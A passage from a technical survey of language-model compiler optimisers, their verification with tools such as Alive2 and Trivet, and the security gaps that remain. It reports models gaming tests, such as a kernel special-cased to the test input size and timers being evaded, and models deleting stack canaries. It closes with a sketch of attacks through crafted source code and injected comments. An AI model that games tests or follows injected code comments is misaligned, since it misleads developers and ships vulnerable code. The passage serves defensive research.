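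Tiwari and colleagues use the model only to speed up training, and Tiramisu's exact check still determines which transformations the finished optimiser may apply. The resulting optimiser produced programs about 4% slower than those from an optimiser trained with exact checks. While searching for good transformations for a set of benchmarks, it also tried 884 illegal ones, against 708 for the other optimiser. The exact check is there to reject these, so the main drawback is a longer search.

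If someone removed the exact check to save time, the error rate in use could be higher than one in 11. This is an inference, but illegal transformations can be faster because they ignore an ordering that the program needs, so a search for the fastest approved version would tend to select transformations that the model had wrongly approved. The risk is greatest for another use that Tiwari and colleagues suggest, in which an algorithm adjusts the transformations step by step to improve both predicted speed and predicted legality. They say that this method must also end with an exact check.

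## Language models that rewrite programs or write new compiler rules

Tiramisu's exact check rejects illegal transformations whatever a model predicts. When a language model rewrites a whole program, there is no such check unless somebody adds one. The usual substitute is to run the new version on some test inputs and accept it if its outputs are correct.

### How SuperCoder rewrites assembly

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to improve on GCC's output. The model receives a C program and the assembly that GCC produces from it at `-O3`, and writes assembly that should do the same job faster. The programs are programming contest entries, averaging about 22 lines of C and 130 lines of assembly. The team used 7,872 for training and 200 for evaluation, with about nine tests each.

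Ideally the new program *P*′ would give the same output as the original *P* on every possible input. No algorithm can decide this in general, so Wei and colleagues check only the inputs in the tests. If *t* is the running time, the reward during training is

*r* = *t*(*P*) / *t*(*P*′) if *P*′ passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

Cutting a program's running time from 10 milliseconds to 8 scores 1.25, and failing even one test scores zero. The model never receives the tests.

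The team started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model whose assembly passed all the tests for 61.4% of the evaluation programs and ran 1.10 times as fast as GCC's on average. After training, the figures were 95.0% and 1.46 times. The best of the 23 existing models they tried, Claude Opus 4, scored 51.5% and 1.43 times. Some of the gains come from good ideas, such as when Claude Opus 4 replaced a loop that counted the ones in a binary number with a single processor instruction.

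The system discards the 5% of SuperCoder's outputs that failed and keeps GCC's version, so the risk comes from the 95% that passed. Some of those programs may still behave differently from the original on inputs outside the tests. The study doesn't count them, so the true share of correct programs could be lower than 95.0%, but not higher. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that existing tools for proving two assembly programs equivalent can't handle the loops and branches in their dataset.

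### Errors that pass the tests

The tests run 96.2% of the lines in the evaluation programs and take 87.3% of the branches, which is fairly thorough by ordinary standards. The branches they miss are likely to include error handling, since tests mostly use valid input. If no test makes a safety check fail, a version of the program without the check will pass every test.

A check can disappear even if the tests run it every time. Take the overflow guard `x > INT_MAX - 10`, which an ordinary compiler has to preserve but a language model may drop. The guard matters for only 10 of the 2³² possible values of `x`, so the probability that *n* random tests all miss the deletion is

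(1 − 10/2³²)ⁿ.

Nine tests have roughly a 1 in 48 million chance of catching the deletion. A million tests would miss it about 99.8% of the time, and it takes about 300 million to have an even chance of catching it.

This assumes random values of `x`. A tester who tries the largest possible integer will find the problem immediately, so a few well-chosen extreme values are more useful than millions of random ones. Tests for contest programs probably include few values that would cause an overflow, because contest problems normally set limits on the input.

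### Missing stack protection

Wei and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4 had removed a security protection, the stack canary, from about a quarter of the programs. They compared GCC's assembly with the fastest passing version out of the model's eight attempts.

A stack canary is a value that the compiler places in memory between a function's local variables and its return address, which determines where the program continues after the function returns. An attacker who writes past the end of a local array to change the return address will normally change the canary too. The function checks the canary before it returns and stops the program if the value is wrong. In one published example, Claude Opus 4 removed this check and replaced a call to a version of `printf` that has extra safety checks with a call to the plain one.

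Ordinary tests can't detect the loss of the canary, because a canary has no effect until a buffer overflows. Such an overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so refinement of the C source doesn't require the canary either. This is another instance of the correctness-security gap, here caused by a learned optimiser.

The rewritten programs were not necessarily exploitable. They were contest entries, and an attacker would still need a memory bug in one of them. Wei and colleagues asked the model only for "highly optimized" assembly and didn't tell it to keep any protections. They don't report how often their own trained model removes canaries.

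This case is simple to fix, because a program can search the new assembly for the check and reject the assembly if the check is missing. Asking the model to be careful would be less reliable. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that when researchers told leading models to write secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid, more than 13% of the programs that passed their tests were still vulnerable. Those models were writing new code, so the rate for optimisation could be quite different.

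### Why rewarding speed favours deleting checks

SuperCoder's reward gives the model a reason to delete checks that the tests rarely exercise. Suppose a check takes up a fraction *f* of the running time, and the tests have a probability *q* of catching its removal. If the model keeps the check, it earns some reward *r*. If it deletes the check, it earns *r*/(1 − *f*) when the tests miss the deletion and nothing when they catch it. Deleting the check gives a higher expected reward when

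(1 − *q*) / (1 − *f*) > 1, or more simply *q* < *f*.

So a check that uses 2% of the running time is worth deleting unless the tests have at least a 2% chance of catching the deletion. For the overflow guard and nine random tests, that chance is about 0.000002%. Very small savings would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in running time, so the incentive to delete checks would be strongest inside loops that run many times.

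The model doesn't have to reason about any of this, because training makes outputs that earn more reward more likely, whatever the reason they earned it. Hiding the tests helps less than one might expect, because a model can still learn that tests rarely contain extreme values.

Wei and colleagues didn't look for deleted security checks, so extending this to them is an inference. However, researchers have repeatedly found models exploiting weak tests when optimising code for graphics processors.

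### Graphics code that exploited its tests

Graphics processors run small programs called kernels, which carry out many calculations in parallel. Kernels do most of the computing for modern AI, so there is a lot of interest in using language models to write faster ones. A standard benchmark, KernelBench, contains 250 problems and compares each new kernel with PyTorch, a widely used AI library.

One problem asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written code that checks whether the input is a table of exactly 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, the size used in the test, and if so returns it unchanged. All the test inputs were between 0 and 1, so this gave the right answer, apparently 374 times faster than PyTorch. The code gives the wrong answer for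 any table of that size that contains a negative number.

Tables of other sizes go to a proper implementation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut was deliberate, which is hard to dispute because it applies only to the exact size used in the test. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task.

Another GPT-5.5 kernel had a less suspicious fault, which could arise even if the model had no information about the tests. It calculated the variance of a set of numbers by subtracting the square of their mean from the mean of their squares. This formula saves a pass over the data but can lose a lot of accuracy when the two quantities are close. The kernel passed the standard tests, but when Zhang and colleagues made the inputs three times larger, its output was off by as much as 0.236.

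To catch both kinds of fault, the team tested every kernel on the original inputs and on three altered versions: three times larger, a hundred times smaller, and with the sign reversed. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard tests but failed the new ones. Zhang and colleagues also compared the kernels with a faster, more realistic setting of PyTorch. Together, the two changes reduced GPT-5.5's measured average speed from 1.43 to 0.88 times PyTorch's, though the change in PyTorch setting accounts for more of that drop than the extra tests.

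A special case like the one for ReLU would be harder for SuperCoder's model to write, because the model isn't given the tests. KernelBench's prompts include the test configuration, and when Zhang and colleagues removed it and reran the models, the four remaining hacks they had confirmed by hand disappeared.

Similar behaviour appears during training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained for speed that moved work to where the timer didn't measure it. It also reused old results that fell within the permitted error. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of hack, including kernels whose output the program never uses. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, 589 submissions (14.5%) exploited the evaluation. The most common trick was calculating with lower precision than the task required, and 134 submissions replaced the functions that measured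 their running time.

*Kevin* (2025) explains some of this by suggesting that when a task is too hard for a model, its only successful attempts may be hacks, which training then reinforces. A more capable model should then hack less, and Kevin's developers switched to a stronger one for this reason. But the stronger model also took shortcuts, and GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models in Zhang and colleagues' study, so greater ability doesn't solve the problem.

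Most of these hacks would make a program slower than advertised or slightly inaccurate, and none of these studies looked for security flaws. The hacks are relevant because they show that an optimiser judged by tests and a timer sometimes drops work that the tests don't check. If that work were a bounds check, dropping it would create a vulnerability.

### Results with newer models

Language models have improved a great deal since Wei and colleagues ran their evaluation. *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 120 C and C++ programs that a compiler could make faster if it were given an extra fact, such as that a list is always sorted. The models had to find the fact in the surrounding code and documentation, then change the source to use it.

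GPT-5.6 Sol found the right fact in 570 of its 600 responses. All 570 resulting changes compiled, and 569 passed validation. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, produced a correct change in only 10% of its responses. These figures aren't directly comparable with SuperCoder's, because changing C source is a different task from rewriting assembly. Still, a current model clearly makes far fewer detectable mistakes. "Correct" again means that the program passed the checks prepared for it. Jiang and colleagues say reliable use still requires validation.

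Giving a compiler new facts is also risky. A model might add the C keyword `restrict`, which lets the compiler assume that a piece of memory won't also be changed through some other pointer. If that assumption is false for some input, the edit introduces undefined behaviour, and ordinary passes may rely on the false assumption when they rewrite the code. An edit that looks harmless could therefore lead to broken code several passes later. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by requiring a run-time check, with the original code as a fallback, wherever the program's specification doesn't guarantee the fact.

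It can also be hard to tell what a model has changed. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Driven Evaluation of LLM Code Optimization*, asked models to speed up C programs in ways that GCC misses. They compared each new program with the original on nine kinds of input and checked its structure for the intended change. Even when told exactly what change to make, 22 models produced a program that passed both checks in only 45.6% of attempts on average.

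That figure is a lower limit, since the structural checker can miss a valid way of making the change. But it means a program can run faster and pass its tests without anyone knowing why it is faster. A similar checker could look for particular protections, such as canaries or memory wipes, and report any that had disappeared.

### Generalising a rewrite into a rule

A language model can write a rule that the compiler will apply to many programs, instead of rewriting a single program. LLVM's InstCombine pass, which contains more than 50,000 lines of C++, is full of small rules of this kind. Each rule has a pattern to look for, a replacement, and often a precondition that must hold for the replacement to be valid.

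Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, built a system called LPG that turns a single example into a general rule. One of its examples is the condition `(16 & (2 << x)) != 0`. Shifting 2 left by `x` places gives 2ˣ⁺¹, which has its single 1 in the same place as 16 only when `x` is 3. A compiler can therefore replace the whole condition with `x == 3`. More generally, if the two constants are 2ᵃ and 2ᵇ, then

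(2ᵇ & (2ᵃ << *x*)) ≠ 0 exactly when *x* = *b* − *a*.

The precondition that both constants are powers of two is essential. If the 2 becomes a 3 (11 in binary), the condition holds both when `x` is 3 and when it is 4, and a rule without the precondition would be wrong for one of those values.

LPG uses a language model to generalise an example into a rule, and accepts the rule only if a formal checker verifies it and a performance model predicts an improvement. It produced an acceptable rule for 90 of 102 examples from LLVM's issue tracker. It succeeded on 74 of the 81 examples that involved only integers, compared with 35 for the best earlier method. It did less well on floating-point calculations, succeeding on 12 of 16, because details such as the difference between 0 and −0 can make a plausible rule wrong.

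Because of the formal check, a wrong suggestion from the model usually leads only to a missed optimisation. When the check takes too long, as it can for complicated rules, LPG repeats it with smaller number types and can accept the rule on that basis. Passing this smaller check is weaker evidence that the rule holds for full-sized numbers.

### Agents that add rules to LLVM

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, tested whether AI agents can turn a general rule into working compiler code. Their benchmark, PeepholeBench, has 19 improvements that people made to InstCombine between September 2025 and February 2026. For each one, the agent received the original request and LLVM's code from just before the improvement, and had three attempts.

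The researchers then made 18,673 variations on the tests for these improvements, such as by removing an `nsw` flag or changing a constant to an extreme value. An agent's patch counted as valid if a formal checker verified that every rewrite was correct and none was predicted to slow the code. A stricter measure also required the patch to do at least as well as the human patch.

| Model | Valid in at least one attempt | Also matched the human patch | Tasks with an incorrect rewrite in any attempt |
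|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 37% | 0 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 42% | 4 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 37% | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% | 26% | 7 of 19 |

GPT-5.4 scored best on validity and among the worst on incorrect rewrites because its three attempts at a task could differ. On a single attempt, 47% to 68% of patches were valid, depending on the model.

The human patches made no incorrect rewrites on these tests, though some made code slower. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since LLVM's developers had reviewed the human patches before accepting them. A reviewer might have caught some of the agents' mistakes too.

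The most common problem was an overly narrow rule, which is safe but less useful. Some rules conflicted with existing ones, so the compiler kept undoing and redoing the same change without finishing. Rules that change a program's meaning are more serious for security, and Xu and colleagues give an example of how a missing precondition can cause this. LLVM can compare two numbers as signed or unsigned. The results agree if both numbers have the same sign, and a flag in the IR records when they are known to. A rule that ignores the flag could replace an unsigned comparison with a signed one when the signs differ. The result of the test "is −1 less than 1?" would then change from false to true, because the bits of −1 represent the largest possible value when read as an unsigned number.

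Programs often check an array index with a single unsigned comparison, which rejects negative indexes as well as ones that are too large. A faulty rule of this kind could let −1 through and allow the program to access memory before the start of the array. Xu and colleagues don't report any of the agents' rules doing this to a real program.

LLVM's existing tests offer limited protection because they compare the optimised IR with expected text. They rarely exposed the agents' errors, and they sometimes rejected good patches. In one task, some agents' patches simplified the sum of eight copies of a one-bit number to 0, which is always correct. These patches failed the test because the expected text contained the longer calculation that the human patch produced. LLVM's developers accepted a similar improvement from the researchers.

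### One wrong program or one wrong rule

A mistake by SuperCoder affects the users of one program, but a wrong rule in InstCombine can affect any program that contains the pattern the rule matches, in any language that compiles through LLVM. The developers of those programs may have tested them carefully and have no reason to suspect the compiler. As with the Vyper bug, fixing the rule doesn't repair binaries that were already compiled with it.

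Most wrong rules would probably cause little harm by accident, like the compiler bugs that Marcozzi and colleagues studied. But an attacker could deliberately write source code containing a pattern that a wrong rule matches, as Tan and colleagues did when they altered a photo editor to exploit a faulty InstCombine rewrite.

People also write faulty rules, and small rewrites of this kind already account for a large share of LLVM's reported miscompilations. Language models could add to the problem by producing rules faster than developers can review them. The agents in PeepholeBench also wrote longer patches than people did, adding a net average of 27 to 44 lines, compared with 18. But a rule is much easier to check than a whole program, because it is short and its precondition can be stated exactly. One careful check also benefits everyone who uses the compiler.

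## What a formal check of the compiler's output can and cannot catch

LLVM's developers often check new rewrites with Alive2, which takes a function's IR from before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that the second version refines the first. This approach, called translation validation, checks one compilation at a time. Nobody has proved LLVM itself correct, which Lopes and colleagues considered impractical for about 2.6 million lines of C++. Translation validation works the same way whether a handwritten pass or a language model produced the second version.

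### How Alive2 checks a rewrite

Alive2 turns both versions of the function into logical formulas. It represents each value as an expression for the number and a flag for whether the value is poison (LLVM's marker for the result of an operation that has gone wrong). The formula for the whole function describes what it returns, what memory contains when it returns, and whether it has done anything undefined. The constraint solver Z3 then searches for an input on which the new version does something that the old version could not. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the rewrite passes. If it finds one, Alive2 prints it as a counterexample.

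An example in Alive2's documentation removes the `nsw` flag from an addition:

```
%add = add nsw i32 %b, %a     ; before
%add = add i32 %b, %a         ; after
```

With the flag, the result is poison if the sum overflows. Without it, the sum wraps around. Write *o*(*a*, *b*) for "*a* + *b* overflows", and leave aside inputs that are already poison. The old version allows any result when *o* is true, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

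¬*o*(*a*, *b*) ∧ (*a* + *b*) mod 2³² ≠ (*a* + *b*) mod 2³².

The second part is never true, so the rewrite passes.

If the rewrite adds the flag instead, the old version has a definite answer for every input, while the new one returns poison whenever the sum overflows. Any inputs that satisfy *o*(*a*, *b*) are therefore a counterexample. With *a* = 2,147,483,647 and *b* = 1, for example, the old version returns −2,147,483,648 and the new one returns poison, so the rewrite fails the check. The InstCombine bug behind the altered photo editor was a mistake of this kind.

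Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, which LLVM had been passing, and reported 47 new bugs. Developers had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper appeared in 2021.

### Loops, time-outs and fixed widths

Alive2's developers designed it to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs. When a rewrite passes, Alive2 prints "Transformation seems to be correct!", with "seems" because the rewrite could still contain a bug that the tool missed.

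Alive2 handles a loop by unrolling it a fixed number of times and ignoring any later iterations, so an incorrect optimisation will pass if its errors appear only after that limit. If an optimisation processes 32 items at once, the original loop must be unrolled at least 64 times to cover two iterations of the new one. When Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen known bugs, it found 29. It missed one because the bug took about 65,000 iterations to appear, one because it involved an infinite loop, and five because of a simplifying assumption about how function calls affect local variables.

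The solver can also run out of time. Lopes and colleagues used Alive2 to check the compilation of five ordinary programs, including SQLite, with a limit of one minute per query. Optimisation changed a function in roughly 24,400 cases. Alive2 proved about 22% of them correct and found 84 violations of refinement. It timed out on another 22% and ran out of memory on 2%, and over half used features of LLVM that it didn't support. Raising the limit to five minutes increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Alive2 may well support more of LLVM now, but these results show that a checker can leave most of a program's optimisations unverified.

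A proof also applies only to the bit width that Alive2 checked. A rule in InstCombine may apply to both 32-bit and 64-bit integers, but proving the rewrite for 32-bit integers does not prove it for 64-bit ones.

Alive2 has two further limits that matter for the failures described earlier. It doesn't look across functions, so it can't check inlining (Lopes and Regehr, *Alive2 Part 1*). It also works only on IR, so it doesn't cover changes the back end makes afterwards.

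### Machine-checked proofs written by a language model

Trivet is a newer checker from the group behind LPG, the system that generalises examples into compiler rules. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trivet replaces the solver with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. A Lean proof can use induction to cover any number of loop iterations, and can treat integer size as an unknown. Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of expert work, so Trivet uses GPT-5.5 to write them.

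Ordinary code first divides the problem into cases and handles those where the original function is undefined or returns poison, since refinement places few requirements on the new version there. The model then has to prove the rest, mainly that the two versions return the same value and that the new one does nothing undefined. In parallel, Trivet has the model suggest counterexamples, which Lean also checks.

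Trivet rejects a proof if the model has left a gap or altered the statement it was supposed to prove. A mistake by the model can therefore waste time but can't get a wrong rewrite approved, as long as Trivet's description of LLVM's rules is right.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 transformations based on real LLVM cases. It proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The one it failed to settle replaces a loop that adds `x` to a total `n` times with the product `x * n`. This is invalid because when `n` is zero and `x` is poison, the loop never uses `x` and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison.

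On 30 valid, loop-free transformations with fixed integer sizes, Trivet proved all 30 correct and Alive2 proved 20, with a limit of two hours for each. This understates how well Alive2 would do in everyday use, because the researchers picked half of the 30 from cases Alive2 couldn't settle in ten seconds. Alive2 proved 5 of those 15. It proved each of the other 15 in under a second, while Trivet's median time on them was nearly eight minutes.

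Alive2 fails to solve some problems that look easy to a person. One rewrite relies on the fact that dividing an unsigned number `x` by `y`, rounding down and multiplying by `y` again never gives more than `x`. Alive2 timed out after two hours on the 32-bit version, and Trivet proved it in under six minutes.

Trivet's proofs for loop-free code cost about $1.50 each on average. That is cheap for a rule that will stay in the compiler for years, but proving every function in every build would be far too slow and expensive. Trivet also handles only integer instructions and one simple kind of loop. It doesn't support memory operations, so it couldn't express the deletion of a memory wipe.

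### Letting a model propose and Alive2 decide

*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (Singh, Feng and Saha, 2026) puts Alive2 inside a learned optimiser. A language model proposes each rewrite, and the system keeps it only if Alive2 accepts it. If Alive2 rejects it, the model receives the error message and tries again.

The optimisation is lazification, which delays computing a function's argument until the function needs it. This saves time if the function often doesn't use the argument, but otherwise it adds overhead. Singh and colleagues trained a version of Code Llama, an older open model, on the output of Wyvern, a tool that uses handwritten rules to decide when to apply lazification.

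The model's output was safe but slow. On LLVM's collection of test programs, average running time was 97% higher than with Wyvern, and the median was about 75% higher. Only 9.8% of the programs ran faster. The binaries were 9.5% smaller on average, although the median size was the same. The model never changed more functions than Wyvern did, and in about 76% of cases it changed fewer functions and the program ran slower.

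Singh and colleagues attribute this caution to the formal check, but the training data probably matters more, since Wyvern had left about 73% of the functions in it unchanged. The model's training didn't involve Alive2. In their tests, only 19 programs failed the checks at first, mostly because of syntax errors, and all 19 passed within nine attempts.

Singh and colleagues also report no violations of the program's meaning, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lazification normally affects two functions at once, because the caller has to pass a small piece of code instead of a value. As Lopes and colleagues described it in 2021, Alive2 checked functions separately and skipped any that used function pointers. Singh and colleagues don't explain how their system dealt with these limits.

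The design is still much safer than accepting any program that passes a few tests. If the checker rejects whatever it can't prove, a bad suggestion only wastes time.

### Failures that satisfy refinement

Even a checker that had none of these limits and could decide refinement for every program would accept every failure in the correctness-security gap. Refinement covers only observable behaviour, *B*, on inputs for which the source program *S* is defined. The checker would therefore accept output in which the compiler had removed a wipe or an overflow guard, or added a secret-dependent branch.

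The wipe comes from an example in Deng and Namjoshi's *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, slightly shortened here:

```c
void foo() {
    int x = read_password();
    use(x);
    x = 0;
}
```

The function reads the same password, passes it to `use` and returns, with or without the last assignment. The two versions differ only in leftover stack memory, which *B* excludes, so refinement holds.

Alive2 follows this rule closely. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation* that it compares the two versions' bytes in a block of memory only if the block is still in use when the function returns. Alive2 should therefore also accept the removal of a wipe that comes just before the program frees the memory.

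In the Linux SHA-256 case, Alive2 should reject the deletion before inlining, because the caller might still read the record, but accept it after inlining. Both results are correct under refinement.

Deleting the overflow guard `x + 10 < x` also passes the check, because the guard affects the result only for the ten values of `x` on which *S* is undefined.

In Lopes and Regehr's example of this freedom, Alive2 accepts a rewrite of `x / y` that returns 8888 when `y` is zero, because the original division is undefined in that case. It rejects the reverse change, which would replace a defined result with undefined behaviour.

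If the programmer had written the guard as `x > INT_MAX - 10`, *S* would be defined on those ten values and would report an error. A version without the guard would continue, so Alive2 would reject it. Random testing would probably miss the deletion, whereas a solver covers all values of `x` at once. A formal check can therefore protect a correctly written guard, but not one that relies on overflow.

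In the third case, an optimiser turns a constant-time choice written with a mask into an `if` statement that tests the secret bit. Both versions produce the same result, and *B* records neither the path taken nor the running time, so refinement holds again.

A formal check also accepts a binary that reads a value twice, because an unsynchronised change by another thread between the two reads is undefined behaviour in C.

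A learned optimiser that kept only rewrites approved by Alive2 could therefore still cause any of these failures. Singh and colleagues mention that Alive2 ignores caching and branch prediction, but as a limit on predicting speed, not as a security problem.

### Why checking for new leaks is harder

One could try adding a second check for leaks, which would have to compare two runs of the same program with different secrets. A refinement check instead compares a run of the optimised program with what the original program could do on the same input.

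Deng and Namjoshi define this precisely. Let *a* and *b* be two different secrets and *c* a public input. The triple (*a*, *b*, *c*) is leaky for a program if someone can distinguish the run on *a* and *c* from the run on *b* and *c*, either by its output or by what the program's variables hold at the end. An optimisation that turns program *P* into program *Q* is secure if

Leaky(*Q*) ⊆ Leaky(*P*).

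In other words, *Q* may keep the leaks that *P* had but must not add any.

They then compared how hard it is to answer two questions about removing dead stores, given both programs and a list of the deleted writes. Checking correctness takes polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the program. A checker confirms that the programs differ only in the listed writes, then repeats the standard analysis to confirm that nothing reads the deleted values.

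Checking security is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can always give the right answer. To see why, take any program *R* that has no input or output. Let `h` be a secret and `l` an ordinary variable, and compare these two programs:

```
P:  R;  l = h;  l = 0;
Q:  R;  l = h;
```

If *R* eventually stops, *Q* leaves the secret in `l` and *P* doesn't, so deleting the last write has added a leak. If *R* runs forever, neither program reaches the secret, so the deletion is secure. A checker that could always decide whether the deletion was secure could therefore always decide whether a program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

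For finite-state programs, whose variables can hold only a limited number of values, the question is decidable but PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows how to solve all such problems in polynomial time.

Deng and Namjoshi conclude that checking for leaks after each compilation is unlikely to be practical. That may be too pessimistic, because their complexity results describe the worst case. Checking refinement is undecidable in general too, but Alive2 is still useful because it unrolls loops only up to a limit. For finite-state programs without loops, checking for leaks is co-NP-complete, and solvers often handle problems of that difficulty well. A bounded leak checker might therefore work on many real functions, though someone would have to specify which data is secret.

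### A safe way to remove dead stores

Deng and Namjoshi's own solution is to build security into the pass. Their algorithm first does a taint analysis, which works out which variables might contain information about a secret at each point in the program. It then removes a dead store only in one of three situations:

- Every path from the store to the end of the function passes through another write to the same variable.
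- The variable is untainted both just before the store and at the end of the function.
- The variable is untainted just before the store, every complete run of the function reaches the store, and no later write to the variable can follow it.

In the password example, `x` is tainted just before `x = 0` and nothing later overwrites it, so the algorithm keeps `x = 0`. If `x = 5` came next, the algorithm could delete `x = 0`, because the 5 would overwrite the password anyway.

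The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and Deng and Namjoshi proved that it never adds a leak, but it keeps some writes that a compiler could safely remove. The user must also specify which inputs are secret, whereas the modified Clang that Yang and colleagues built uses a heuristic based on the form of the write.

They also examined other optimisations. Constant propagation, which replaces a variable with its known value, adds no leak under their definition as long as it is correct. Giving every assignment its own variable is riskier, and LLVM does this in mem2reg, one of its first passes. The password then goes into `x1` and the zero into `x2`. If the compiler later stores these in different places, the wipe is still there but no longer erases the password. Their definition doesn't cover running time, so even an optimisation that they prove secure could add a timing leak.

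### Compilers proved to preserve constant-time code

For timing, researchers have proved that some compilers never turn constant-time source into leaky machine code. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, describes the usual model, in which a program leaks the condition of every branch and the address of every memory access. Let *L*(*P*, *c*, *s*) be the list of everything that program *P* leaks when it runs with public input *c* and secret *s*. The compiler preserves constant time if

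*L*(*S*, *c*, *s*) = *L*(*S*, *c*, *s*′) for all *c*, *s*, *s*′

implies the same equation for the compiled program *T*.

For a library such as HACL\*, whose developers had verified the source and still got leaky binaries from LLVM, the theorem would supply the missing guarantee that compilation doesn't introduce leaks. It doesn't fix source code that already leaks.

Researchers have proved this property for a slightly modified CompCert and for the compiler of Jasmin, a language designed for cryptography. According to Barthe, Jasmin's compiler can also erase the stack memory that a function used. *SECOMP* (2024) reports separate work showing that CompCert preserves protection against attackers who probe memory.

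*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports that one person spent 18 hours a week for 38 weeks adapting the existing correctness proof of Bedrock2, a small research compiler. Passes that don't change what the program leaks needed little work. The proof for dead code removal needed 140 new lines, and the proof for generating RISC-V instructions needed 426. LLVM is far larger and changes constantly, so a similar proof for it seems a long way off.

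Few projects use these compilers. Geimer and Maurice point out that a language like Jasmin requires developers to rewrite large parts of a library, and that a verified compiler may be hard to fit into an existing build system. CompCert's moderate optimisation also deters users outside safety-critical fields such as aviation, according to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021).

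Adding a security check to LLVM would avoid some of these problems, but LLVM would first need information about which values are secret. *VellSSLH* (2026) takes this approach to a related kind of leak, in which a processor mispredicts what a program will do next and briefly runs the wrong instructions. Programmers label the secret inputs, a modified Clang carries the labels into the IR, and a separate checker examines the finished IR. A similar check for constant-time code would also have to cover the machine code, because Clang's back end can still turn a conditional move into a branch.

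## Could crafted source steer a learned optimiser into an insecure result?

An attacker who knows of no suitable compiler bug might try to mislead the model inside a learned optimiser instead. The source would look harmless, as it did in the sudo and zero-knowledge cases, but the attacker would choose its details so that the model makes a decision that ends in an insecure binary. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an attack. To succeed, it would have to meet four conditions:

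1. The source changes the model's decision.
2. The decision leads to a wrong or leaky transformation.
3. The result passes the tests or proofs that the system requires.
4. The attacker can reach the flaw when the program runs.

There is evidence for each of the four conditions separately, but much of it comes from systems that only resemble learned optimisers. It would also be harder to write source that meets all four than source that meets only one. For instance, an edit that misleads the model may make the program slower, and the optimiser may then discard the result.

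### Misleading a model of code

Small edits can mislead models of code even when they barely affect what the program does. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) gives an example in which a model's prediction changes after someone adds print statements for logging. It also matters where the edit is made. In an example from *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (2021), renaming a randomly chosen variable doesn't fool a model that summarises code, but renaming a carefully chosen one does. Attacks that searched for good places to edit were about 1.5 times as successful as those using the best earlier method. The models in these studies analysed code and did not optimise it.

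Language models may also follow instructions they find in the code. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) put requests for something insecure in the comments of unfinished code, then had ten open models complete it. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of the completions had a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks. The ordinary tasks used different code, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so large that the comments very likely matter.

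Those models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones were no safer than the smaller ones. Munir and colleagues also give one example with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It refused a direct request for code that would let users set their own administrator attributes, but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a to-do comment. A human reviewer would probably notice a comment like that.

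*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious attack, which adds apparently meaningless characters to correct example code of the kind a coding assistant might find online. Four open models given these examples wrote vulnerable code 84.29% of the time on average across 35 programming questions. In one case, the correct code copies an array, and the attacker wants the model to write a version that copies one element too many and so writes past the end of a buffer.

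This is fairly close to an attack on an optimiser that rewrites programs, since the model turns correct code into slightly wrong code. But a coding assistant only borrows from its example, whereas an optimiser has to preserve the whole program's behaviour, and its output is usually tested. The models were also small and are now old, so the attack may succeed much less often on current ones.

### What a learned optimiser reads

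An ordinary compiler discards comments before optimising. SuperCoder's prompt contains the original C source alongside GCC's assembly, so comments and variable names can reach the model. This makes both kinds of attack possible in principle, though Wei and colleagues didn't test for them.

Removing comments and replacing names before prompting the model would be a simple precaution, but it would not remove all the text an attacker controls. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation* (2026), a study of adversarial attacks on code models, includes a prompt that calls for dead code stored as text in a variable the program never uses. A filter that removes only comments would leave that text in place. A system could avoid the problem by giving the model only the assembly, but the model would lose any useful information the source provides.

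MLGO's inlining network receives only numbers, so an instruction in a comment can't affect it. An attacker would have to change those numbers, for example by adding a branch to a function or passing it a constant. Abusabha and colleagues list LLVM options that report which calls the compiler inlined and which it didn't, so the attacker could easily find out which edits worked.

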